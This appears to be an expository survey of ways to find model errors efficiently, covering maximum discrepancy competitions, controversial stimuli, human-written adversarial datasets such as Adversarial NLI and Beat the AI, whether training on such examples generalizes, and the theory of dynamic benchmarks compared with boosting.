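A's accuracy − B's accuracy = (disagreements A got right − disagreements B got right) / all items.

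Suppose models A and B disagree on 800 items in a pool of 10,000, and people side with A on 450 and with B on 350. A is then 1 percentage point more accurate on the whole pool. If people had labeled 800 items drawn at random, only about 64 would have been disagreements, too few to detect a 1-point difference reliably.

However, these labels don't show how accurate either model is. The models might be right on all 9,200 items where they agree, or they might share hundreds of errors there.

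### From image quality to image labels

The method comes from research on human vision. *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* (Wang and Simoncelli, 2008) compares formulas that predict how people perceive an image. Its simplest example is the contrast between a bright square and its darker background. One formula takes the difference in brightness, and the other divides that difference by the brightness of the background. By the first formula, a square of brightness 20 on a background of 10 has the same contrast as a square of 110 on a background of 100, but by the second it has ten times as much. If people easily see more contrast in one of the images, the first formula is wrong.

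Their main experiment compared two measures of image quality. Mean squared error averages the squared differences between corresponding pixels in a distorted image and the original. The structural similarity index, which Wang and Simoncelli had helped to develop, compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small patches. Starting from a noisy photograph, a program held one measure constant while changing the pixels to make the other as high or as low as possible. It then did the same with the measures swapped.

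Ten photographs at ten noise levels produced 200 pairs of images. Five people, one of them an author, saw each pair twice and chose the better-looking image. At medium and high noise, they could easily tell apart images with equal squared error. Images with equal structural similarity were harder to tell apart, and at high noise people disagreed about which looked better. Wang and Simoncelli concluded that structural similarity was the better measure. They added that such a contest can show a model is wrong but can't prove one right.

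Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *I Am Going MAD*, adapted the contest to models that name the object in a photograph, and called it a maximum discrepancy competition. They collected 168,000 unlabeled photographs from Flickr and ran 11 classifiers on them. For each of the 55 pairs of classifiers, they selected the 30 photographs on which the two classifiers' labels were furthest apart in WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings from general to specific. WordNet places two breeds of dog close together and a chihuahua far from a watermelon.

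Both classifiers also had to give their labels a probability of at least 80 percent. This rule excludes errors near the point where a classifier's answer changes.

Five graduate students judged whether each of the 1,650 selected photographs contained the object that each classifier had named. Exactly one classifier was right on 53.5 percent of the photographs. Both were wrong on 13.6 percent, and both were right on 32.9 percent, for example when a photograph showed guacamole in a mortar. The judgments therefore favored neither classifier on nearly half the photographs, even though the two had disagreed about them. Disagreement guarantees that at least one classifier is wrong only when the question has a single right answer.

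The resulting ranking was close to the one from ImageNet, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean the same order). One model fell from third place to seventh. It may really be worse on unusual photographs. But the 30 most extreme disagreements for each pair aren't a random sample of that pair's disagreements, so the share a model gets right can't be converted into a difference in accuracy, unlike the share in the example with 800 disagreements.

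### Making inputs that divide the models

A pool of real photographs may contain few useful disagreements, especially on a task that models have nearly mastered. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, made their own images instead. To get model A to see a 7 and model B to see a 3, they gave each image the score

min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)},

where p_A(7) is A's probability that the image contains a 7. If A gives 0.9 to a 7 and 0.1 to a 3, and B gives 0.8 to a 3 and 0.05 to a 7, the score is 0.8, the smallest of the four terms. A program started from random noise and changed the pixels to raise the score. The researchers counted an image as controversial if it reached 0.75.

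For handwritten digits, the researchers compared nine models on 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones. Thirty people viewed every image and rated how likely it was to contain each digit. A second experiment with small color photographs compared seven models on 420 controversial and 60 ordinary images. They ran this second experiment twice, each time with new controversial images and 30 people.

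The models that best predicted people's ratings had learned both what images in each category look like and how to tell the categories apart. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of other people's ratings did. When both models in a pair had learned only to tell digits apart, the image usually looked meaningless to people, so both models were wrong.

On ordinary digits, though, the model that won the first experiment predicted people's ratings less well than models that had learned only to tell digits apart. The ranking on controversial images could therefore mislead someone choosing software to read ordinary handwriting.

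Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, applied the method to text. They compared nine models, from a table of two-word frequencies to GPT-2, by asking people which of two eight-word sentences they were more likely to encounter. In some pairs, both sentences came from real text, and two of the models strongly favored different ones. For example, GPT-2 gave a higher probability to "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" than to "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand". Another model, ELECTRA, ranked them the other way, as did all ten people who saw the pair.

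For other pairs, a program replaced words in a real sentence to lower the probability one model gave it without lowering the other model's. For example, it changed "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" to "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", which ELECTRA rated at least as likely as the original. People generally preferred the original sentences, even when one of the strongest models rated the altered ones at least as likely.

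The experiment had 100 participants in ten groups. Each group judged a different set of 144 selected or altered pairs, for a total of 1,440 pairs and 14,400 judgments. GPT-2 predicted people's choices best overall. Among pairs of real sentences, the nine models did not differ significantly on random pairs, but there were many significant differences between them on controversial pairs. The number of pairs doesn't explain this, because each model's score came from 90 random pairs but only 80 controversial ones.

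Selecting pairs by model disagreement also brought in more pairs on which people disagreed. At least nine of ten people chose the same sentence in 52.2 percent of the random pairs, but in only 36.6 percent of the controversial pairs of real sentences. Verifiers would therefore still need to separate label variation from model errors.

### Ranking language models with few judgments

Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, used the same approach to rank eight chatbots. They generated 30,000 instructions in each of four areas: science, mathematics, writing and coding. For each pair of chatbots, they selected the ten instructions that produced the least similar responses, with a penalty for instructions that resembled each other. Thirteen postgraduates compared 280 pairs of responses in each area, or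 1,120 in all.

The overall ranking matched that of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on a very large number of votes, in the top five places and differed only in the order of the last three. Feng and colleagues also compared selected instructions with random ones in mathematics, using seven chatbots. The ratings ranged from 947 to 1028 with random instructions and from 802 to 1157 with selected ones. The selected instructions also reproduced the chatbots' order on an established mathematics test except for the bottom two places, while with the random ones, the second-best chatbot came fifth. This was a single trial, but it suggests selection saves a good deal of human work.

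If two chatbots give different final answers to a math problem, at least one is wrong. But two stories can be completely different and equally good, so low similarity between them doesn't imply that either chatbot has failed. The selected writing tasks were mostly open-ended, and the judges tended to prefer longer responses, so the writing ranking may partly reflect that preference.

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, ranked ten reward models, which score responses by how much people would probably like them. After rescaling each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, the researchers looked for pairs of responses with the largest value of

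|(A's score for response 1 − A's score for response 2) − (B's score for response 1 − B's score for response 2)|.

They selected ten such pairs of responses for each pair of reward models, or 450 in total, from 10,000 possible comparisons. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then chose the better response in each pair. Three researchers judged 200 of the pairs, and their majority verdict matched Claude's on 94.5 percent of them. Across five runs, the ranking was much more stable than with the same number of randomly selected pairs.

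The ranking differed considerably from that of RewardBench 2, a static benchmark. The model in last place agreed with Claude only 24.9 percent of the time. Whenever two models prefer different responses, exactly one of them matches Claude's verdict, so the average agreement rate across the ten models would be about 50 percent even if every model were excellent. The rate shows how a model compares with the other nine, but not how often it would be right on ordinary responses.

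### Errors that models share

The method's main weakness is that it can't find errors that both models make in the same way. These can be a large share of all errors. Wang and colleagues noted that on ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 photographs that are difficult for image classifiers, two of their classifiers gave the same wrong label to 3,149, or 42 percent. A search for disagreement between those two would have skipped all of them.

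A person trying to fool a model can find an error even if every other model makes it too. For example, a writer who knows that lampposts don't move can test a model on that fact. A search for disagreement among the versions of RoBERTa in Adversarial NLI would have missed every error that they all made in the same way. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues pointed out that human attacks are slow, costly and limited by what people imagine about the model, but they left the search for failures common to all models to future work.

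The results on Colombian law suggest that adding models with different weaknesses helps, but the number of pairs of models grows quickly. With 30 photographs per pair, 11 classifiers require 1,650 labels, and a twelfth requires another 330.

Shared errors can also be found by labeling a random sample of the items on which the models agree. In the example with 600 shared errors, the models agree on 9,200 items. A sample of 500 would contain about 33 of the shared errors, enough to estimate each model's accuracy to within about 2 points. Labeling the sample and the 800 disagreements takes 1,300 labels instead of 10,000. However, sampling only finds shared errors that are already in the pool, while a writer can invent new cases.

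### Selecting by a model's own uncertainty

Researchers with only one model can instead ask people to label the items it is least certain about. This is a common way to choose new training data, but "Beat the Machine" found that it misses errors the model makes with confidence. A second model can expose some of these errors, and the maximum discrepancy competition for image classifiers was designed to find them.

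In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) tested whether a model's uncertainty can be used to find items that are ambiguous to people. They used two sets of images that many people had labeled. One has 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles with about 50 labels each, and the other has 3,572 faces with up to ten labels each for the emotion shown. They measured how evenly each of eight models spread its probability over the possible labels and compared this with how evenly people had spread their votes.

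In the results, from September 2026, the rank correlations were only weak to moderate, between 0.24 and 0.35 for the photographs and between 0.41 and 0.55 for the faces. Disagreement among the eight models' chosen labels did no better, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.42. All eight models gave the same label to 50.4 percent of the photographs and 33.5 percent of the faces even though people had not been unanimous.

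The figure for the photographs sounds worse than it is, because a single dissenting vote among about 50 counted as human disagreement. The models' shared label differed from the majority label on only eight of those 5,044 photographs, but on 103 of the 1,195 faces. If the majority labels are right, all eight models made the same error in these cases, so searching for disagreement among the models would not have found them.

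The weak correlation is a problem for anyone who hopes to save money by collecting extra human labels only where models are uncertain or disagree, though not necessarily for someone looking for model errors, who would rather avoid ambiguous items. Some recent projects direct human work in a similar way. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) used disagreement among six models to choose which of 30 label definitions experts would revise, and included some low-disagreement labels too. *When Models Disagree* (2026) proposes sending people the public comments that several models still interpret differently. If the results for images also hold for text, this would miss many comments that people interpret differently from one another.

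## Do models trained on the found cases get better at anything else?

Adversarial examples are usually meant for training as well as testing. For Adversarial NLI, Nie and colleagues trained round 2's target model on examples from round 1, and round 3's on examples from rounds 1 and 2. Ideally, each new model would be better at the task in general, but it might only learn to handle the kind of example people write to fool a model.

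Telling the two explanations apart requires tests that people wrote without a target model, and a comparison with training on the same amount of ordinary data. Higher scores on adversarial tests aren't enough, because both explanations predict them.

### Replacing ordinary examples

Nie and colleagues compared two RoBERTa models trained on equally large datasets. They trained one on all of SNLI and MultiNLI, about 943,000 examples. For the other, they replaced about 163,000 of these examples with the Adversarial NLI training data. This raised accuracy on Adversarial NLI's round 1 development set from 48.0 to 73.3 percent. Accuracy on SNLI went from 93.2 to 93.3 percent and on MultiNLI stayed at about 91 percent. A second comparison with less training data had a similar result, with changes of at most half a point on the ordinary tests.

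Nie and colleagues concluded that models learn more from each adversarial example than from each ordinary one, even for SNLI and MultiNLI. The differences are too small to support that conclusion for these two ordinary datasets. Still, the swap removed examples of the kind these tests contain, and the scores didn't get worse. With 780,000 ordinary examples left, removing the others may have made little difference.

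They also used "stress tests", each aimed at one known weakness of inference models. Adding the adversarial data raised RoBERTa's score on numerical reasoning from 62.1 to 80.6 percent, and its scores on antonyms by 4 to 5 points. Its scores on negation, misleading word overlap, long texts and spelling errors changed by less than a point. Over a third of the examples that had fooled the models in rounds 1 and 2 involved numerical reasoning, so the training data included plenty of it, and the improvement carried over to an independent test. Many examples also relied on negation and similar devices, but the negation score barely changed.

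### Stronger targets and ordinary questions

For *Beat the AI*, people wrote 10,000 training questions against each of three models: BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. Bartolo and colleagues trained new models on each of these sets and on a fourth set of 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions about the same passages. The table gives RoBERTa's F1 scores on four tests. Natural Questions consists of real search queries, and DROP is another adversarial dataset, written against BiDAF.

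| Training questions | Ordinary SQuAD | Natural Questions | DROP | Written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 82.8 | 62.8 | 39.4 | 22.1 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 66.9 | 55.4 | 39.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 63.6 | 52.6 | 38.8 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 61.6 | 51.2 | 41.0 |

The stronger the target, the worse the new model did on ordinary SQuAD questions. On questions that had fooled RoBERTa, a new RoBERTa model trained on questions written against BiDAF, a weaker target, did almost as well as one trained on questions written against RoBERTa. A weak target that takes less compute may therefore be the better choice for collecting training data.

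BiDAF couldn't learn from any of the adversarial sets. Its F1 score on ordinary questions was 54.3 percent after ordinary training and about 20 percent after adversarial training. It didn't improve on the type of question that had fooled it either, so a model apparently has to be fairly capable already to benefit from training on the questions it gets wrong.

Bartolo and colleagues suggested that questions become less like SQuAD's as the target model gets stronger, or that BERT and RoBERTa have trouble learning from data designed to beat them. Faulty questions may also contribute. The researchers reviewed only a sample of each worker's training questions, and more of the test and development questions failed the human check as the target got stronger.

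Adding ordinary data to the adversarial sets restored performance on ordinary questions. When Bartolo and colleagues combined each adversarial set with the full SQuAD training set of about 88,000 questions, RoBERTa scored between 86.5 and 86.7 percent on ordinary questions, compared with 86.3 percent after training on SQuAD alone. Adding the training questions written against RoBERTa raised its score on test questions written the same way from 26.7 to 45.9 percent. The combined sets were only about a tenth larger than SQuAD, so their size can hardly explain the 19-point gain.

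### Assigning writers at random

SQuAD's questions came from an earlier project with different workers, which may account for some of these differences. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by assigning writers to groups at random. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and the third wrote ordinary questions with no model involved. Each group wrote five questions per passage for the same 10,000 passages, taken from the openings of Wikipedia articles, and produced about 50,000 questions. The project involved 741 writers, took seven months and cost about $50,000.

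Writers earned 75 cents for five questions. In the two adversarial groups, they earned another 15 cents for each question the model got wrong, so their pay doubled if the model got all five wrong.

Questions that fool a model differ from ordinary ones both because people write differently when they are trying to fool it and because the failed attempts have been dropped. Kaushik and colleagues separated these effects by adding a set of adversarial questions chosen at random, whether or not they had fooled the model. If two of the five adversarial questions about a passage fooled BERT, those two went into a "fooled" set, two drawn at random from the same five went into a "random" set, and two of the ordinary group's questions about that passage went into an ordinary set. All three sets therefore covered the same passages equally often, with 11,330 training questions in each. The three sets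 built around ELECTRA had 14,556 each.

The researchers trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on these sets, with ten training runs for each combination. They tested the results on the adversarial questions from *Beat the AI* and on 12 outside datasets, which include biomedical, news and trivia questions. The table averages their figures for the share of exactly correct answers, using the sets built around BERT:

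| Training questions | BERT: adversarial tests | BERT: outside tests | RoBERTa: adversarial tests | RoBERTa: outside tests | ELECTRA: adversarial tests | ELECTRA: outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 16.9 | 23.4 | 32.8 | 38.0 | 20.6 | 29.5 |
| Random, from the same writers | 19.5 | 30.2 | 33.5 | 42.6 | 24.0 | 34.5 |
| Ordinary | 17.7 | 33.2 | 24.3 | 43.9 | 20.6 | 35.9 |

On the outside datasets, ordinary questions were the best training data for all three models. BERT did significantly better with them than with adversarial questions on nine of the 12 datasets, and on six of those by more than 10 points. On SQuAD, it answered 56.4 percent of questions exactly right after training on ordinary questions and 42.6 percent after training on questions that had fooled BERT. The clearest exception was DROP, where RoBERTa scored 34.1 percent after training on those questions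 and 24.4 percent after training on ordinary ones. People had written DROP against a model too, so this is another case of adversarial training helping on an adversarial test.

Even on adversarial tests, the benefit depended on which model was being trained. RoBERTa gained about 9 points on average from either adversarial set, but BERT and ELECTRA gained only from the random adversarial set. When ELECTRA was the target, adversarial questions didn't improve ELECTRA's results on these tests.

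The random set beat the fooled set in every column of the table. Kaushik and colleagues concluded that trying to fool a model might matter more than succeeding. Bad labels could also explain the result. Writers earned the bonus whenever the model's answer was too far from their own, and the checkers saw only about a fifth of the questions. Questions with a wrong answer key tend to look like successes, so the fooled set probably contained more of them.

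Selecting the questions that fooled the model also changed the mix of question types. In development sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 in the random set and 50 in the fooled set. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so writers had little reason to ask for them, and few of the date questions they did ask fooled it. A new model trained on the fooled set therefore had few examples of a common type of question. Bowman and Dahl had objected that adversarial tests leave out what the target model already does well, and the same gap appears here in the training data.

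### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik and colleagues collected only one round. Wallace and colleagues suspected that the benefits take longer to appear, so they collected 20 rounds of inference examples. To make this affordable, they used only ten passages, from old books on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday. They also reduced the labels to two, entailed or not entailed.

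In each round, the researchers collected 550 hypotheses in each of three conditions. Writers in the first condition saw no model, those in the second faced a RoBERTa model that never changed, and those in the third faced one that was retrained after every round on everything collected so far. Nobody could take part in more than one condition. Three people checked each label, and if they disagreed, two more checked it and four of the five had to agree. This left 7,684 examples from the no-model condition, 7,102 from the fixed-model condition and 6,911 from the updated-model condition.

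For the test, eight researchers wrote 1,000 examples about the same ten passages without using a model. Fifteen workers labeled each one, and Wallace and colleagues dropped the 21 examples on which fewer than ten workers chose the intended label. On the rest, individual workers were right 93.2 percent of the time.

Models trained on ordinary data were ahead for the first four rounds, but then their accuracy leveled off. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the updated-model condition reached 84.4 percent accuracy. It made 26 percent fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, so the latter's accuracy was about 79 percent.

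Wallace and colleagues checked these differences with McNemar's test, which uses only the items that exactly one of two models got right and estimates how likely such an uneven split would be by chance. Updated-model data beat both ordinary data (p < 0.01) and fixed-model data (p < 0.05), and fixed-model data beat ordinary data (p < 0.05). The fooling rate also fell in the updated-model condition, which is consistent with these results.

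Adversarial examples cost about twice as much as ordinary ones. But Wallace and colleagues judged that buying fewer adversarial examples was still better value, because the ordinary data had stopped helping.

The examples from the updated-model condition were longer and more varied than the ordinary ones, and had fewer annotation artifacts. A hypothesis-only model correctly predicted 69.7 percent of their labels, compared with 75.4 percent for the ordinary examples. But some of the benefit seems to have been specific to RoBERTa. ALBERT, a different model, scored 85.8 percent when trained on the updated-model data and 83.1 percent when trained on ordinary data, so the updated-model data reduced its errors by 16 percent.

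The significance tests account for chance in the choice of test items, but not in the choice of writers. Each condition had only 104 to 121 workers, and the researchers ran the process only once. Three of the researchers wrote 680 of the test examples, guided partly by the categories that Williams and colleagues developed to describe Adversarial NLI. The test may therefore resemble adversarial data more than everyday inferences do, even though nobody wrote it to fool a model.

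### What could explain the different results

Kaushik and colleagues' fooled set has about three training questions per passage, whereas Wallace and colleagues ended up with nearly 700 examples per passage. In Wallace and colleagues' experiment, ordinary data still gave better results after four rounds, when writers had produced 220 examples per passage. A model presumably needs to see enough common cases before it benefits from difficult ones. If so, Kaushik and colleagues' question-answering experiment stopped long before adversarial data could have matched ordinary data.

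The choice of test matters at least as much. Wallace and colleagues' test had new authors but familiar passages. They also tried their final models on two outside tests: HANS, which contains sentences with misleading word overlap, and the part of MultiNLI whose genres are missing from its training data. Models from all three conditions scored about the same as the model they started from. Neither experiment found that adversarial training data helped more than ordinary data on unfamiliar, non-adversarial text.

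Mixing in ordinary data is only a partial remedy. Kaushik and colleagues also combined each of their sets with 23,100 ordinary questions from a version of Natural Questions. RoBERTa scored about 73 percent on other questions from that source, whichever set they added. But on the 12 outside datasets, it averaged 46.6 percent with the Natural Questions data alone, 47.7 percent after they added their own ordinary questions, 47.0 percent after they added random adversarial ones and 42.2 percent after they added questions that had fooled BERT. Ordinary data seem to protect performance on similar questions. *Beat the AI* tested this by mixing in SQuAD and measuring the result on SQuAD, and it used almost nine ordinary questions for every adversarial one, compared with two in the later experiment.

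Label checking may explain some of the remaining difference, because only Wallace and colleagues verified every training example. Nie and colleagues found that verified model errors were much more useful for training than the same number of unchecked examples, especially in later rounds. The opposite happened with the fooled and random question sets, where most labels had no independent check.

### Larger language models

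All these experiments used models that are tiny by current standards. Recent studies with larger models mostly select difficult examples from existing data, so they test whether it helps to train on examples a model gets wrong, but not whether it helps to have people write examples intended to fool it.

In the closest comparison, *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 SNLI examples, then replaced up to 1,500 of these with others that the fine-tuned model had got wrong. Average accuracy went from 59.6 to 59.4 percent on six difficult outside tests, including the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, and from 79.6 to 78.6 percent on five easier ones. Neither change was statistically significant.

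Bad labels were the likely reason. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the added examples and disagreed with the label on 54 percent of them, compared with 4 percent in the original data. A rate close to this is expected for such an accurate model. The model's predictions differed from about 7.5 percent of SNLI's labels, so if 4 percent of the labels are wrong and the predictions differ from nearly all of those, wrong labels account for about half of the model's apparent errors. Choosing examples on which the model was uncertain worked better. Of these, 24 percent had bad labels, and training on them raised scores on the difficult tests by about 1.5 points but made little difference on the easier ones.

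Ordinary fine-tuning had a larger effect than either choice. It lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on the difficult tests by 5 points, from 64.8 percent. Training on any single dataset can damage the broad skills a large model already has, so ordinary data are a less safe baseline than they were for BERT.

Training on a single level of difficulty also transfers poorly. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used results from thousands of language models to sort the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels, then fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one level at a time. The gains were largest on neighboring levels. On one reasoning benchmark, training on the hardest questions made models worse at the easy ones. This matches the fall in SQuAD scores in *Beat the AI*. Kordi and colleagues likewise recommended a range of difficulties.

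Reinforcement learning can give a different result. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) used a method in which the model attempts each problem several times and is rewarded for attempts that do better than the group's average. If every attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing, so easy problems soon stop being useful. Training on the 10 percent of problems that the model failed most often raised one model's accuracy on school mathematics by 39 points, compared with 35 for a random 10 percent and 8 for the easiest 10 percent. A computer can check the answers to these problems, so bad labels are probably much rarer than in SNLI. The evidence that the benefit extends beyond these problems is weak. On a harder competition, the model trained on difficult problems solved 40.0 percent and the original model 33.3 percent, a difference of one problem out of 15.

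Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) came closer to the full loop in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Over eight rounds, they compared a reward model's preferences with human ones. Whenever the model preferred the wrong response, they retrieved eight similar pairs of responses from a large pool for labeling. When it preferred the right response with low confidence, they retrieved fewer, such as four if it gave that response a 60 percent chance. Language models labeled the new pairs, using similar human-labeled pairs as a guide, and the researchers trained the next reward model on the result.

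A further automatic stage brought the data to 26 million pairs. After that, one of their models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3 percent on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in their comparison had 70 billion parameters and scored 73.8 percent. This broad improvement came from the whole pipeline, including much more data and strict human labeling, so the comparison can't show how much the search for errors contributed.

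## Can the loop run out of progress?

The longest of these experiments ran for 20 rounds, too few to show what would happen if people kept going indefinitely. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) proved that three rounds of an idealized process always bring a large improvement if the classifiers are already accurate. After that, progress can stall, however many rounds follow.

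### The idealized loop

The theory assumes a fixed target distribution, meaning all the inputs that matter and how often each one comes up. Every input has one of two labels, and at least one of the classifiers that researchers could train would label them all correctly. A round has three steps:

1. Researchers train a classifier that gets at most a share ε of the current training data wrong.
2. People search for its errors and return a perfect random sample of everything in the target distribution that it gets wrong.
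3. The researchers mix these errors in equal parts with the starting data and the errors from each earlier round. The result is the next round's training data.

The final model is a majority vote of all the classifiers, and the goal is to make its error on the target distribution much smaller than ε. Even an error of 1 percent could include the cases that matter most in use.

If training were perfect (ε = 0), the loop would finish quickly. Each new classifier would be right on every error found so far, so no two classifiers would get the same input wrong, and a vote of three would never be wrong. *Simple and Fast Algorithms for Interactive Machine Learning with Random Counter-examples* (2018) studies a similar case, in which the learner discards every hypothesis that conflicts with a counterexample it has seen. But real training always leaves some errors, so a new classifier may repeat old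 ones.

### Why three rounds help

Suppose for now that the starting data match the target distribution. A majority vote of three is wrong only when at least two classifiers are wrong on the same input, so we need to know how often that can happen.

The second classifier's training data are half starting data and half errors of the first. It gets at most ε of the whole mixture wrong, so it can get at most 2ε of either half wrong. The third classifier's data have three equal parts, and it can get at most 3ε of any part wrong:

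| Classifier | Training data | Largest possible error on the starting data | Largest share of an earlier classifier's errors it can repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Starting data | ε | – |
| Second | Starting data and the first's errors | 2ε | 2ε |
| Third | Starting data, the first's errors and the second's errors | 3ε | 3ε |

The first two classifiers are both wrong on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of inputs. For the first and third, the limit is ε × 3ε = 3ε², and for the second and third it is 2ε × 3ε = 6ε². The vote's error is therefore at most

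2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε².

With ε = 0.01, the vote is wrong on at most 0.0011 of inputs, or about one in 900, compared with one in 100 for the first classifier.

The true limit is lower, because a classifier can't make its maximum number of errors on every part of its data at once. If the second classifier gets 2 percent of the starting data wrong, it has to get all of the first one's errors right. This reduces the limit from 11ε² to 6ε². But 6ε² is smaller than ε only when ε is below one sixth, so the argument gives no guarantee for classifiers that get a fifth of their training data wrong.

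### Why more rounds may not help

Shirali and colleagues also proved that the vote's error can stay at ε²/8 or more for any number of rounds. In an example based on their proof, ε = 0.01 and each classifier gets 200 of 80,000 equally common inputs wrong. One of the 200 is the same input every time, and the other 199 are new.

People find the shared error in every round, but it is only one of the 200 inputs they return. It therefore never makes up more than half a percent of the training data, and a classifier can get it wrong every time while staying within the 1 percent error it is allowed. Every classifier gets this input wrong, so the vote does too, even if some votes count more than others. The vote's error rate is one in 80,000, or ε²/8.

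Later classifiers can also repeat errors that earlier ones had corrected. After 200 rounds, each round's errors make up less than half a percent of the training data, so a new classifier could repeat every error from round 1 and still meet the 1 percent limit. Giving some rounds more weight doesn't remove the problem, because the proof holds for any choice of weights.

This is a worst case. The proof shows that a bad sequence of classifiers is possible, and its example requires an especially unlucky classifier from each training run. Shirali and colleagues noted that other sequences could make the error arbitrarily small. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* says only that progress "can stall after a few iterations".

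The two limits are also far apart. With ε = 0.01, three rounds guarantee an error of at most one in 900, and the lower limit is one in 80,000, so the error could still fall by a factor of 88 without contradicting either theorem. Shirali and colleagues wrote that there is no provable benefit after three rounds, meaning that the guarantee stays proportional to ε².

### Boosting

Boosting, which trains classifiers on their predecessors' errors and combines their votes, is much older than dynamic benchmarks. Schapire (1990) proved in *The Strength of Weak Learnability* that it can reduce the error as far as one likes, even with a training method that does only slightly better than guessing.

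Schapire's procedure also starts with three classifiers. The second trains on data that the first gets right exactly half the time. The third trains only on inputs where the first two disagree, much like a search for disagreement between models. If each classifier misclassifies at most a fraction ε of its own training data, their majority vote has an error of at most 3ε² − 2ε³, or about 0.0003 for ε = 0.01. Treating this vote as a single classifier and repeating the procedure lowers the error further each time.

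AdaBoost, a later boosting method, changes the weight of individual inputs. In the example with 80,000 inputs, the shared error would gain weight each time a classifier got it wrong, until some classifier had to get it right. The dynamic benchmark in the theory can change only the weight of a whole round, so it can't single out the shared error from the 199 others.

Shirali and colleagues worked out what a dynamic benchmark could achieve with AdaBoost's weighting. After t rounds, the error is at most

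e^(−(1 − 2ε)²t/2).

With ε = 0.01, this falls below one in 80,000 after 24 rounds, so the vote in the example would have no errors left. They considered the method impractical because it requires summing weights over every possible input and drawing random samples from the target distribution. People who search for errors supply only the inputs that a classifier gets wrong.

### A two-level design

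As a compromise, Shirali and colleagues proposed running the three-round process three times. The second run starts from a mixture that includes the errors of the first run's vote. The third run's mixture also includes the errors of the second run's vote. A final vote combines the results of the three runs.

If the starting data match the target distribution, the final error is at most 543ε³. For ε = 0.01 that is 0.00054, about half of the 0.0011 guaranteed by a single run. But 543ε³ is smaller than the single-run bound of 11ε² only when ε is below about 2 percent, so the extra work doesn't improve the guarantee for less accurate classifiers.

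The design takes nine rounds instead of three, and the rounds must run one after another because separate teams working at the same time might find the same errors. A third level would take 27 rounds, more than the 20 that Wallace and colleagues had collected in the longest experiment known at the time.

A second level of Schapire's procedure squares the error again, making it proportional to ε⁴. Shirali and colleagues proved that a second level of dynamic benchmarking can't guarantee this, because the error can be as high as ε³/2. This is because people in the two-level design always search the whole target distribution, where the first vote's remaining errors are extremely rare, while Schapire's procedure searches within each run's own training mixture, where those errors are common.

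### When some labels are random

So far every input has had one correct label. Shirali and colleagues represented disagreement among annotators by assuming that a share δ of the target distribution has labels decided by a coin toss. This is extreme, but 100 people in ChaosNLI did split evenly on whether someone gliding with a parachute was "falling to safety".

Any classifier gets half of the random items wrong, which adds δ/2 to its errors. Its errors on all other inputs add at most ε in the first round. The random items' share of the errors that people return is therefore at least

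(δ/2) / (δ/2 + ε).

With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.025/0.035, or 71 percent. Mixing these errors equally with the starting data raises the share of random items in the training data from 5 percent to at least 38 percent after one round. By the same reasoning, the share is at least 44 percent after three rounds.

When δ is larger than ε, the general theorem guarantees that random items keep at least a fixed share of the training data for a number of rounds proportional to δ/ε. After that, the guarantee weakens because a classifier trained on so many random items may get more of the clear ones wrong, and those errors then dilute the random items. Even before that point, random items can take up so much of the data that the classifiers learn too little about everything else.

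Verifiers only partly solve the problem, as with ambiguous labels in general. If every real error and half of the random items pass the check, the share of random items in the first batch falls only from 71 to 56 percent.

Boosting has a similar weakness. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) describes how randomly flipping a small share of the training labels can make AdaBoost go badly wrong, even though the original good classifier is still good. Yoav Freund designed an alternative, BrownBoost, to cope with such noise, and the paper presents experiments in its favor.

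### Simulated rounds

To see whether bad sequences occur in practice, Shirali and colleagues simulated the simple loop on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 small color photographs in ten categories, and on 50,000 randomly chosen examples from SNLI. No people took part. A program used the datasets' labels to identify wrong answers and gave those items more weight in the next round.

They first trained a small neural network on each dataset and kept only the items it labeled correctly. This ensured that a network of the same design could get every remaining item right. They then ran the loop 100 times on CIFAR-10 and 50 times on SNLI, with different random starting points.

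On both datasets, the vote's average error stopped falling before it reached zero. The spread between runs on CIFAR-10 also stayed about the same from round to round. The researchers concluded that good runs stay good and bad runs stay bad, but runs could swap places without changing the spread. In their appendix, a run's error at round 4 had almost no relation to its error at round 25 (a correlation of 0.18, which could be due to chance).

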